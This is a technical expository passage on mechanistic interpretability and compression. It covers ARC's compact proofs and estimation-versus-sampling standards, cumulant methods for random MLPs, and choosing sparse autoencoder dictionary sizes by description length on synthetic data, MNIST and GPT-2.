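The first shortened proof uses little more than the division into three paths. In the sequence 3, 17, 50, 20, for example, a mixture of 3 and 17 can do no more harm than the worse of the two alone, because the head outputs a weighted average. The proof therefore checks only simpler sequences that end in 20, have 50 as their maximum and contain at most one other number, such as 3, 3, 50, 20 and 17, 17, 50, 20. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. This "cubic" proof takes 2^25 FLOPs, about four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees 95.3 per cent accuracy. The guarantee loses some accuracy because the proof counts a sequence as wrong if the model fails on any of the simpler sequences checked in its place.

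To use less than cubic compute, the program has to stop checking every combination of maximum, last token and third number. Numbers far below the maximum get little attention, so the program groups them and assumes that each distorts the output as badly as the worst one. It also calculates the most harmful direct-path contribution once, over all possible last tokens, and uses that value in every case. These changes reduce the compute to 2^21 FLOPs and the guarantee to 70.2 per cent.

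Even that figure depends on a trick for adding worst cases. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose one quantity is −10 in case A and 0 in case B, while a second is within 1 of +10 in case A and within 1 of 0 in case B. Their sum is never below −1, but adding their separate minimums gives −11, because the minimums come from different cases. Moving the second quantity's average in each case into the first before taking minimums gives −1. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

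Variations on these ideas gave 100 sub-cubic proof strategies, or 102 including the cubic and brute-force ones. The table shows a few of them, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks and the other figures rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | FLOPs | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
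| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, attention table simplified | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Sub-cubic, attention table simplified further | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

In larger networks, the proofs in the last two rows would take less computation than the plain sub-cubic one, but at this size they take at least as much. The evidence that shorter proofs give looser bounds therefore comes mostly from the two big steps, from brute force to cubic and from cubic to sub-cubic.

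### Measuring understanding

The last column gives Gross and colleagues' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained, which is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the structure the proof relies on is real. For brute force that is 64 logits for each of 2^24 sequences, or 2^30 numbers. For the cubic proof we count three 64-by-64 tables and two small ones for position, or 12,800 numbers. Across the strategies, proofs that left fewer dimensions unexplained tended to be shorter, which Gross and colleagues take as a sign that compact proofs need understanding.

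By this measure, the cubic proof leaves more unexplained than a printout of the network's mere 8,320 weights would. The measure treats all the table entries as free to vary, but they aren't, since the tables are products of thinner matrices. It also ignores the precision needed to state each number, which a count of bits would have to include.

They used a different test for faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what happens inside the network. Some sub-cubic proofs replace the whole attention table with its main pattern, which is that larger numbers get more attention. On average, that pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varies between networks. At a fixed proof length, networks with a higher ratio had tighter bounds. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, a straight line accounts for 41 per cent of the variation, and an increase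 of 100 in the ratio goes with a bound about two percentage points higher. The effect is in the expected direction but modest, and the networks may differ in other ways that also affect the bound.

### Why the bounds loosen

Interpretability researchers often test whether a part of a network matters by deleting it. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent. Most experimenters would test no further, but a proof has to allow for the most damaging values that the unexplained part could take.

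This becomes a bigger problem when errors pass through several steps. The attention table is the product of several matrices. If the program multiplies them out and then keeps only the main pattern, the error is small. But multiplying them out takes much of the computation, so a shorter proof simplifies each matrix first. Each simplification adds a small error, and the proof must allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

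A hundred errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't use information about the signs has to allow for a total of 1. This gap can widen at every layer as the errors are multiplied through the network. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up, in which case more interpretability work would not help.

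ARC concluded that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. One toy network can't establish that, but this one gives little reason for optimism about such guarantees. It has a single layer and a simple task, and the shorter proofs already lose 30 points of accuracy.

### Approximating the errors

Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same network. It roughly follows the cubic proof, but it estimates the likely size of an error term where the proof puts a worst-case limit on it. ARC reports, without giving figures, that the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are. The cubic proof's bound differed from the true accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points.

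The comparison is a little unfair to the proofs, because a lower bound is supposed to lie below the true value, while an estimate can miss in either direction by any amount. Gabriel Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, shows how far off a heuristic estimate can be, using the number of ways to fill in a Sudoku grid. Treating all 27 rules (one for each row, column and box) as independent gives 0.00003 valid grids. Building the boxes correctly first, and treating only the rows and columns as independent, gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10^21, and neither calculation contains any sign that it is so far off.

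### No exchange rate between length and tightness

ARC describes proof length and tightness of bound as counterparts of the two halves of total surprise, but unlike those halves, which are both in bits, they have no common unit. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations of any network's mechanism, also treats accuracy and simplicity separately. Without a common unit, one proof clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on both measures. The cubic proof is 16 times as long as the sub-cubic one and guarantees 25 points more accuracy, so the method doesn't determine which explanation is better, or whether either is better than none.

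Which proof scores better depends on the missing exchange rate between FLOPs and bits, as a few made-up rates show. Suppose a receiver wants to know whether the network gets each of the 16.8 million sequences right, and uses the proved bound as the probability that it does. If the network is in fact right 99.92 per cent of the time, the receiver still needs 1.2 million bits after the cubic proof and 8.6 million after the sub-cubic one. If each FLOP counts as one bit, the totals are 34.8 million for the cubic proof and 10.7 million for the sub-cubic one. The cubic proof then does worse than the baseline of 16.8 million bits, which comes from giving each sequence a probability of one half. At a tenth of a bit per FLOP, the totals are 4.6 million and 8.8 million, so the cubic proof does better. The two proofs tie at roughly a quarter of a bit per FLOP, and there is no particular reason to pick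 a rate above or below that.

### Random sampling as the standard

By 2025 ARC had moved to comparing explanation-based estimates with random sampling, which runs the network on N random inputs and averages the results. This comparison needs no exchange rate, because both methods are measured by their compute and their error. The expected squared error of sampling is Var/N, where Var is the variance of the output over inputs. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for every network, a suitable explanation lets an estimator get an average squared error of at most Var/N in about the time that N runs would take. In the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, ARC researcher Hilton (2026) presents this as a practical intermediate target on the way to complete understanding.

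The proofs about the four-number network would fail this test, though they were not designed for it. By Gross and colleagues' FLOP counts, the cubic proof takes as much compute as four runs of the network. We calculate that the average of four random runs would have a typical error of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the cubic bound. A more efficient implementation would reduce the compute needed for each run and favour sampling even more.

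The estimates must also be mechanistic, which can make them less accurate than sampling. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator tries 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. ARC says the estimator should then return 100/2^n, which is practically zero. A sampler would return 1 and would very probably be closer. ARC replies that if the network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator should not return 1 until it is given that explanation.

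This handicap makes sense because ARC wants to measure the chance of catastrophic behaviour too rare to turn up in tests. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find one case. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

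Unlike a count of bits, the new standard limits an explanation's length but doesn't otherwise penalize it, so a ten-bit explanation and one as long as the network score the same if they lead to equally good estimates. The standard also gives less credit for partial progress. In surprise accounting, noticing the final OR gate of ARC's circuit saves about 149 bits net. But that observation alone gives an estimate of 0.75 for the average output, while a single random test returns TRUE and gives the correct average of 1. Since the output never varies, sampling has no error, and only an exact explanation or a check of all 256 inputs can match it.

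### Both standards on the same small networks

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, allows a direct comparison. Some of its small trained networks read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest. The smallest of these reads two numbers, has 10 weights, and is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs.

Its output follows a different linear formula in each wedge-shaped region of the input plane. ARC counts 14 bits for checking the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them, 4 bits for comparing the two coefficients in four of the regions, and 22 bits for finding that the coefficients in the two remaining regions agree to within one part in 2^11. The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise remaining. The explanation also does well at estimating error, because it gives the error rate in a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

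ARC judges that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into selecting the network, and such a match is its test of full understanding. The match is uncertain because ARC has no separate measurement of the optimisation. We think at least one of the 40 bits is surplus, because swapping the network's two hidden neurons changes the pattern of signs but leaves the same network.

Checking region by region stops working as networks get deeper, because the number of regions grows exponentially. The bits of surprise would soon exceed the bits in the weights, and the calculation would become slower than sampling. For a network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the checking and roughly matched sampling. ARC thinks it has a more or less full understanding of this network.

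The next network ARC studied closely has 432 weights and is right 95.3 per cent of the time on lists of ten numbers. ARC found that one neuron tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest, and that several others compute similar maximums with one number left out. Using this idea, it built a larger network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. ARC does not count this as success, because it could not turn these findings into an estimate of the trained network's accuracy that competes with sampling. The findings would meet the standard used in many interpretability papers. ARC would consider such an estimate a major breakthrough, and it thinks a full understanding, measured in bits, would be even harder to reach.

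### Networks with random weights

The best results so far are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Each layer of these networks multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each result. The task is to estimate the network's average output over random inputs from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

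The method summarises the whole input distribution with statistics called cumulants, which it passes through the network one layer at a time. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' average values, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the distribution departs from one. At a width of 256 neurons there are 65,536 second-order entries and 16.8 million third-order ones before allowing for symmetry, so the method has to stop at some order K. In wide networks of fixed depth, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width.

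Wu and colleagues proved that the best version reaches a given error faster than sampling by a factor of n, provided the depth is fixed and the error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial functions at each neuron, while most of the experiments used the more common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

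Gross and colleagues' compact proofs give a bound that holds for the particular network being studied, while this theorem from Wu and colleagues gives a guarantee only on average over random networks. The estimate for any one network could therefore be badly wrong, but the method never has to assume that small errors combine in the worst way.

The cumulant method has its largest advantage over sampling on rare events. Wu and colleagues tested both methods on four-layer networks that signal whether a final value exceeds a threshold, giving each about as much compute as 5,695 samples need. Sampling does worse than guessing zero once an event is rarer than one in 5,695, while the cumulant method kept its relative error under 30 per cent for events a hundred times rarer still. However, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often do worse than sampling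 when compared by running time instead of FLOPs, since nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware.

Depth remains the main weakness. In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, ran a public competition to estimate the average activations of random networks within a fixed FLOP budget. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first phase, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, tended to be variations on sampling. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one contestant describes spending most of the effort on an analytic method before switching to an improved form of sampling, which did 2.2 times better than plain sampling at equal compute. For the second phase, which closed to entries on 17 October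 2026, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to give cumulant methods a better chance.

### What a trained network would need

The estimator receives no explanation for a random network, because the network has no learned structure to explain. These results show that reasoning from the weights can beat sampling, but they don't test whether an explanation helps. ARC compares the results to the base case of a proof by induction, and training to the much harder inductive step. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the estimator then needs information about which ones to track.

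One of ARC's proposals for this uses description length again. ARC suggests first finding an estimator that works, without any explanation, on every network that can't be efficiently compressed. The explanation of a trained network would then be a much shorter program that quickly rebuilds it, and the estimator would analyse that program instead. The program would need to be short because any pattern left uncompressed might make the estimate wrong. ARC has since said that the scheme doesn't quite work as stated. A network could begin by putting its own weights through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the estimator might then need a short description of the function's output, not of the weights.

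## Choosing the size of a feature dictionary: synthetic data and handwritten digits

Unlike ARC's estimators, which start from a network's weights, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start from its activations. The people who train an SAE have to decide in advance how many features its dictionary will hold, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. If there are too few, a single feature has to stand for several concepts, and if there are too many, the SAE may split one concept between several features.

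The two usual measures of an SAE, its error and its L0, aren't enough to choose a dictionary size, because both tend to favour more features. A large dictionary can contain everything in a smaller one, so its best achievable error is never higher. It can also store common combinations as single features, which makes the codes sparser. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, an SAE with 16,384 features had an L0 of 43.4 and a mean squared error of 1.72. With 32,768 features, both were lower, at 41.5 and 1.59. For GPT-2, however, going from 768 to 1,536 features cut the error from 2.72 to 2.22 but raised L0 from 35.2 to 39.5. At the limit, the dictionary is just a copy of the data, with one feature for every activation vector, an L0 of 1 and zero error.

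### Bits for the code and bits for the dictionary

A research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed a way to choose the number. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had no satisfying definition of a feature at the time, and its researchers wondered whether one idea could supply both the definition and the count. They suggested defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". Put the activations in a matrix A, with one row per input. A factorization writes this matrix, at least approximately, as

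A = SD,

where each row of D is a feature vector and each row of S is the sparse code for one input. The note adds the information in S to the information in D and calls the sum "total information". More features make D longer, while sparser codes make S cheaper to state, so the sum may be smallest somewhere in between.

The researchers measured the information by sorting the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins, with a range set by the largest entry in any of their experiments. They took the share of entries in each bin as the probability of an entry there, then added up the surprisals of all the entries. Most entries of S are zero, so each zero adds little to the total. For example, if 95 per cent of the entries fall in the zero bin, each zero adds 0.07 bits. The total does not include the error, which they treated separately.

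They tried this on synthetic data whose true features were known. They generated sparse vectors, with a chosen length and number of nonzero entries, and projected them at random into 32 dimensions. Then they ran a dictionary-learning algorithm with many dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, and plotted each solution's error against its total information. The solutions "bounced" when the dictionary size matched the true number of features. The dictionaries with the best trade-offs between error and information were that size, and they also came closest to the true features.

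We constructed an example to show why the true number of features can score best. Suppose there are 64 true features in 32 dimensions. Each feature is either fully on or off, and every sample has exactly three on, with all combinations equally likely. There are 41,664 combinations, so identifying one takes log2(41,664) = 15.35 bits. With 100 bins, each dictionary entry takes at most 6.64 bits on average, so we allow 213 bits for a feature vector of 32 entries. We spread the dictionary's bits over a million samples.

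| Dictionary | Features | Active per sample | Code bits per sample | Dictionary bits per sample | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the 32 raw numbers) | 32 | 32 | 213 | 0 | 213 |
| The true features | 64 | 3 | 15.35 | 0.01 | 15.4 |
| All single features and pairs | 2,080 | 2 | 16.93 | 0.44 | 17.4 |
| All triples | 41,664 | 1 | 15.35 | 8.86 | 24.2 |

By L0, the dictionary of triples ranks first and the true features rank third. But the triples don't shorten the code, because naming one item out of 41,664 takes exactly as many bits as naming three out of 64, and they make the dictionary 651 times as large. A dictionary with fewer than 64 features also does badly. Dropping one true feature saves 213 bits once, but about 47,000 of the million samples contain that feature, and each of them then needs either a much longer code or a correction.

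The true features beat the triples only because their dictionary takes fewer bits to store, so the advantage per sample shrinks as the number of samples grows. With a billion samples, it is less than 0.01 bits per sample. If the features varied in strength, the true dictionary would have a clearer advantage, because a stored triple fixes the ratio between its three parts.

The researchers built the synthetic data as sparse sums of a fixed set of features, but a real network's activations may not have that structure. Anthropic wrote that finding such bounces in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to be found, but it reported none. It asked readers to treat the note like a few minutes of preliminary results at a lab meeting.

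### Dictionary learning before neural interpretability

Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) had already counted bits for a dictionary in signal processing, in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*. They described data such as small image patches as sums of a few dictionary vectors plus an error. Their total covers the error, the coefficients and the dictionary itself. They find the best model for each combination of dictionary size and sparsity, then keep the combination with the shortest total. Unlike Anthropic's total information, theirs also measures the error in bits, so they can compare models by that total alone. They also check that the total is shorter than a raw description of the data, which means the net saving must be positive.

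Ramírez and Sapiro wanted to replace tuning by hand with a measure of the model's quality that did not depend on later stages of the application. A standard method for removing noise from images required its user to set the patch width, the dictionary size and several other values, and the only reason for any choice was that the cleaned picture looked better. They could still check their choices against practical results in denoising and classification. Someone who wants to know whether an SAE has found a network's real concepts has no comparable result to check against.

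The approach has continued outside interpretability. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets its training objective as three code lengths, for the residual, the coefficients and the dictionary vectors. The penalty on each vector depends on whether any sample uses it, so training can remove vectors that save fewer bits than they take to encode.

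### Features that people can understand one at a time

Ayonrinde and colleagues turned their two-part code for activations into a rule for choosing an SAE. Among SAEs within a permitted error, the best is the one with the shortest description, which they call the MDL-SAE. The error can be either the squared difference between the original and reconstructed activations or the language model's prediction loss when the reconstructions replace the originals.

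Compression alone would not make the features understandable. A powerful nonlinear decoder might need fewer bits, but the effect of one entry in its code could depend on all the others. A dictionary of 1,000 features has about half a million pairs, and nobody could keep the interactions between them all in mind. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call independent additivity, which says that the explanation of several features together should be approximately the sum of their separate explanations. In their example, a reader can understand "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" separately and then combine them into "the big blue bouncy ball".

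An ordinary SAE decoder meets the requirement because it only adds up the features' contributions. Some other designs also meet it, such as trees in which a feature can be active only when its parent is. The requirement also determines how to count the bits. If each feature has to make sense separately, the description length of a code is the sum of the features' individual description lengths, each of which is at least that feature's entropy.

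This rule makes some descriptions longer than necessary. In our invented case, coding each of the 64 features separately takes 17.5 bits per sample instead of 15.35, because it doesn't use the fact that exactly three are on. We accept the two extra bits so that we can read the features one by one.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also give a rough upper limit on the length of a code. If D is the number of features and each nonzero entry takes B bits, the limit is

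L0 × (B + log2 D).

Each active feature needs B bits for its strength and log2 D bits to identify it among the D features in the dictionary. With B = 5, an SAE with 1,024 features and an L0 of 20 needs 20 × 15 = 300 bits. An SAE with 32,768 features and an L0 of 15 also needs 15 × 20 = 300 bits. Here, cutting the number of active features by a quarter saves bits only if the dictionary grows by less than a factor of 32. A sparser SAE can therefore have a longer description length if its dictionary is too large. On GPT-2, a typical SAE likewise has a shorter description length by this formula than either a fully dense code or an extremely sparse one.

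### The selection procedure

The full procedure replaces this limit with entropies that it estimates from data. It has five steps:

1. Fix the largest error that the reconstruction may have. For small datasets, measure the error on examples that the SAE did not see in training.
2. Train a set of SAEs, with different widths and levels of sparsity, that all stay within this error.
3. Find the precision that the codes need, by rounding their values more and more coarsely until the error exceeds the tolerance.
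4. For each feature, calculate the entropy of its rounded values over the data, zeros included, and add up the entropies.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest sum.

In an example of the fourth step, an SAE has 1,000 features. Each is active on 2 per cent of inputs, and when active it has one of 32 equally common strengths. We calculate that each feature has an entropy of 0.24 bits, so the SAE needs 241 bits per input. A feature that never fires would add nothing to this total. The rough formula, with an L0 of 20, gives about 300 bits.

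The sum leaves out the decoder because Ayonrinde and colleagues assume a large dataset. In our invented case, the sum of entropies is 17.5 bits for the true features and 16.8 for the dictionary of triples. The omission therefore reverses the result, and the procedure would choose the triples. Choosing by Anthropic's total information would avoid this mistake at a million samples, because that measure counts the bits in D. The case is artificial, particularly because its features have only one strength.

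The choice of tolerance in the first step can also decide which SAE wins. One may give the shorter description when a large error is acceptable, and another when the error has to be small. *Structuring Sparsity*, which compares feature blocks with single directions in an image network, offers a less arbitrary way to choose the tolerance, based on what the activations are used for. In its experiment, DINOv3's activations were degraded step by step to test how well simple classifiers could still use them. The paper reports almost no loss in recognising or outlining objects until the activations retained only about 80 per cent of their variance, whereas estimating depth required about 90 per cent.

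Two SAEs can preserve different information even when their errors fall within a well-chosen tolerance. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and about 31 active per token. One SAE in each pair was trained to minimise squared error as usual, while the other was also trained to preserve whatever a linear predictor could extract from the activations. Their squared errors differed by at most 0.31 per cent, but the second type did 10.6 to 11.4 per cent better on a measure of how much the linear predictions changed. This gain did not extend to every possible prediction, and the second type did worse on a standard grammatical test of GPT-2. Step two of the procedure would treat the two SAEs in each pair as equally faithful.

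### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the procedure on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on the images themselves, so each feature is a picture. These SAEs keep the largest entries across a batch of inputs and set the rest to zero, which fixes the average number of active features per image but lets the number vary from one image to the next. They trained most of the SAEs for more than a thousand passes through the data.

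The tolerance was a mean squared error of 0.0150. Rounding the nonzero values to about 5 bits changed the error by about 0.0001, and the error varied between the SAEs by roughly the same amount. The comparison therefore held error nearly constant, which a plot of error against L0 does not do.

Narrow SAEs needed many active features per image. Their features looked like small fragments that could belong to many digits, and the densest ones began to resemble the components that ordinary statistical methods find. In this range the description length rose linearly with L0, because most of the bits encoded the strengths of the active features.

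Very wide SAEs needed few active features, but identifying each one took more bits. Their features looked like whole digits, close to particular images in the dataset. Such an SAE works much like a lookup of the most similar stored example rather than breaking a digit into reusable parts.

The shortest description lay between these extremes. Its features looked like pen strokes, longer than the fragments but still usable in several digits. Choosing by sparsity alone would have led to the whole digits instead. The result is encouraging because a person asked to describe handwriting would probably also choose strokes.

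The evidence that strokes are the more interpretable features is visual. Ayonrinde and colleagues displayed a sample of features from each SAE and described them, but did not ask other people to rate the features or use them for a task. Visual inspection works for pen strokes, which everyone recognises, but a feature of a language model is a list of numbers with no picture attached. Because the SAEs described images, the experiment also did not test whether the shortest description picks out the concepts a neural network computes with.

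MNIST is also a single small dataset. The procedure leaves out the bits needed to describe the features themselves, and these add more per image when there are fewer images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the standard training set has 60,000 images. If each pixel of a feature takes 5 bits, by our calculation every 1,000 features add about 65 bits per image, roughly as many as four more active features would take at 15 bits each. Counting these bits would favour narrower dictionaries. The minimum might stay at the strokes or move towards the fragments.

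The wide SAEs may also have scored worse because their training ended early. Ayonrinde and colleagues stopped it because the SAEs were overfitting the training images, and the resulting features were noisy. The same widths might have scored better with millions of digits to train on.

A minimum on MNIST is also weaker evidence for the right dictionary size than a minimum on synthetic data. Anthropic's researchers knew how many features they had put into the synthetic data, and the minimum was at that number. Nobody knows how many distinct strokes handwriting has, or whether there is an exact number. Any curve that is high at both ends has a lowest point somewhere between them. The MNIST result shows that a moderate number of reusable parts describes digits compactly, but not that this number is correct.

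Ayonrinde and colleagues noticed that the description length began to rise at about the width where more features became "dead", meaning that they never fire. They did not test this systematically. If the pattern holds elsewhere, counting dead features would be an easy way to tell that a dictionary has grown too large.

### Looking for a minimum in language models

No one yet seems to have plotted a comparable curve for a language model, showing description length against dictionary size at a fixed error. One obstacle is the compute needed to train a separate SAE for every width and level of sparsity. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggested adding the entropy to the training objective, so that a single run could search for the minimum description length directly.

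*Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent*, a follow-up post, uses description length to choose between two codes from the same dictionary. Suppose a third feature vector equals the second minus α times the first. Then the first two vectors, each at strength 1, add up to the same activation as the first at strength 1 + α and the third at strength 1. Both codes have two active features and the same error, so L0 and accuracy can't distinguish them. The post proposes choosing the code whose strengths are more common, and therefore take fewer bits to send.

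The post reports three features in an SAE for Gemma 2 that roughly fit this pattern. Automatic labels described one code in terms of symbols and the other in terms of expressing inability. But α was only 0.01, and at 5 to 7 bits of precision, strengths of 1 and 1.01 will usually round to the same value. The choice would then depend on which of two almost identical vectors is active more often, which is a weak reason to prefer one label to the other.

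*Structuring Sparsity* has the most complete count of bits since the MNIST experiment, again for images. It finds that descriptions are shortest when features are grouped into blocks of two to four dimensions, so its minimum is in block size rather than the number of features. Much of the saving comes from specifying which blocks are active, rather than which single features, because there are fewer of them to pick. In our own example, picking 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes 78 bits, while picking 30 single features out of 3,000 takes 239. The paper also checks its result without counting bits, which the MNIST experiment does not. When blocks could have up to 16 dimensions, they made substantial use of only about three on average, in agreement with the bit count.

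Studies that vary dictionary size in language models have mostly used other standards. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) trained a separate SAE for each model, layer and size, and judged the sizes by how well the features worked for unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). It kept the sparsity settings the same across sizes, whereas a comparison of description lengths would have to keep the error the same. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* measures the rate by the number of active features, so identifying one feature out of a million adds no more to the rate than identifying one out of a thousand.

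Recent evidence suggests that a language model may have no best dictionary size in the moderate range. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models (language models that turn a text into a single list of numbers). About 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in SAEs of all five larger sizes. This goes against the common view that features split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. For prefixes, places and species, SAEs of one of the two largest sizes recovered the concepts best at every level, from general to specific.

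Peng and colleagues explain this by supposing that the models build their representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that an SAE finds the most common ones first. They prove that, under certain conditions, any smaller dictionary that describes everything exactly must allow at least twice as many active features per input. They call this maximum number of active features the "description length", though it isn't measured in bits. The true number of atomic features is unknown, and they think it is probably very large.

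If they are right, the dictionary size that gives the shortest total description depends on how much text the dictionary has to cover. Suppose a feature vector takes 5,000 bits to store and saves 10 bits each time the feature is active. It must be active more than 500 times to save more bits than it takes to store. A feature for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens therefore shortens the total description only when the text exceeds 500 million tokens, and rarer concepts need more text. The synthetic data had a fixed number of features, but in language the best dictionary size could keep growing with the text. If the total leaves out the dictionary's bits, any feature that shortens the code is worth adding, even if it occurs only once.

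## A GPT-2 sparse autoencoder: bits per token and the cost of the dictionary

A dictionary must cover a certain amount of text before it saves more bits than it takes to describe. That amount depends on the model and the SAE, and the figures needed to calculate it for GPT-2 are public. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) released twelve SAEs, one for each layer of the smallest GPT-2. The SAE for layer 8 has about 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active on an average token. It explains about 93 per cent of the activations' total variance, so its squared error is about 7 per cent of that variance. Bloom trained it on 300 million tokens of web text.

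### Three codes for one token

Ayonrinde and colleagues put these figures into their upper limit on the length of a code, L0 × (B + log2 D). They allow B = 7 bits for each strength, which is an 8-bit number without its sign, since SAE strengths are never negative. With D = 25,000, log2 D is 14.61, so the code takes

65 × (7 + 14.61) = 1,405 bits per token.

About 950 of these bits name the active features, and 455 give their strengths.

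The paper compares this result with two extremes. One is to send the raw activations, which takes 7 × 768 = 5,376 bits. The other is a dictionary with an entry for every activation that could occur, so that only one feature is active at a time. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE was trained on sequences of 128, so this dictionary has 50,257^128 entries. The paper reports 13,993 bits per token for it.

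That number is wrong by the paper's own formula, which with L0 = 1 gives

7 + 128 × log2(50,257) = 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits.

The printed figure is the product of the two terms, 1,999 and 7, but it should be their sum, because the sender names one entry and gives one strength. A reader queried the figure under the earlier online version, and one of the authors confirmed the multiplication. An entry that already equals the whole activation vector doesn't need a strength, which leaves 1,999 bits. The SAE still has the shortest code of the three, as the author's reply pointed out. The correction only swaps the other two, so raw activations come last.

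### Repaying the dictionary

A receiver needs the dictionary to decode the 1,405 bits. The calculation that follows is ours. The dictionary contains 25,000 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 19.2 million numbers, which take about 134 million bits at 7 bits each. If each token saves 5,376 − 1,405 = 3,971 bits, the total savings exceed the size of the dictionary after roughly 34,000 tokens. Spread over Bloom's 300 million training tokens, the dictionary adds less than half a bit per token.

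Seven bits per number is only a convenient choice. *Structuring Sparsity* uses ½ × log2 N bits for each free number in a dictionary used for N tokens. This rate is common in MDL because the error of an estimate from N examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and digits finer than the error are useless. The rate is 7.5 bits at 34,000 tokens, so the break-even point hardly moves. At 300 million tokens it is 14 bits, and the dictionary still adds only 0.9 bits per token.

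### Paying for the missing 7 per cent

The larger problem is that the two codes reproduce the activations with different accuracy. The SAE loses 7 per cent of the variance and the raw code loses almost none, which is why Ayonrinde and colleagues call their comparison "slightly unfair". A fair baseline is a dense code with the same error as the SAE. A dense code sends numbers for the activations directly, without a dictionary of features.

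Suppose for simplicity that the 768 numbers are independent, Gaussian and equal in variance. Shannon's formula for lossy codes then gives

768 × ½ × log2(1/0.07) = 1,473 bits per token.

The saving falls from 3,971 bits to 68, and the break-even point rises from 34,000 tokens to about two million. Counting the bits needed to correct the SAE's residual gives the same saving. An ideal dense code at 7 bits per number would leave about 0.006 per cent of the variance unexplained. Under the same assumptions, correcting the SAE's output to that standard takes another 3,903 bits, which brings its total to 5,308, again 68 below the raw code.

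A saving of 68 bits per token is small enough for rounding to change it substantially. With Bloom's unrounded figures (an L0 of 65.47, 24,576 features and 92.57 per cent of variance explained), the saving is 27 bits per token, and it takes about five million tokens to save as many bits as are needed to describe the dictionary.

On the other hand, the formula uses more bits than necessary to name the SAE's features. It encodes them in a particular order, like the list of positions in the neuron example, although the decoder adds them up and the order makes no difference. There are about 2^302 ways to order 65 features, so a code that ignores order saves 302 bits. *Structuring Sparsity* uses such a code, counting only the bits needed to specify the unordered set of active blocks. Counted this way, the SAE needs 1,103 bits, which is 370 fewer than the dense code.

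Two codes with equal squared error may still raise the model's prediction loss by different amounts. When Bloom's reconstructions replace the activations at layer 8, GPT-2's average prediction loss rises from 3.3 to 3.45. A Gaussian code would put its errors in different places, and one would have to test whether they raise the loss more or less.

### Unequal variances

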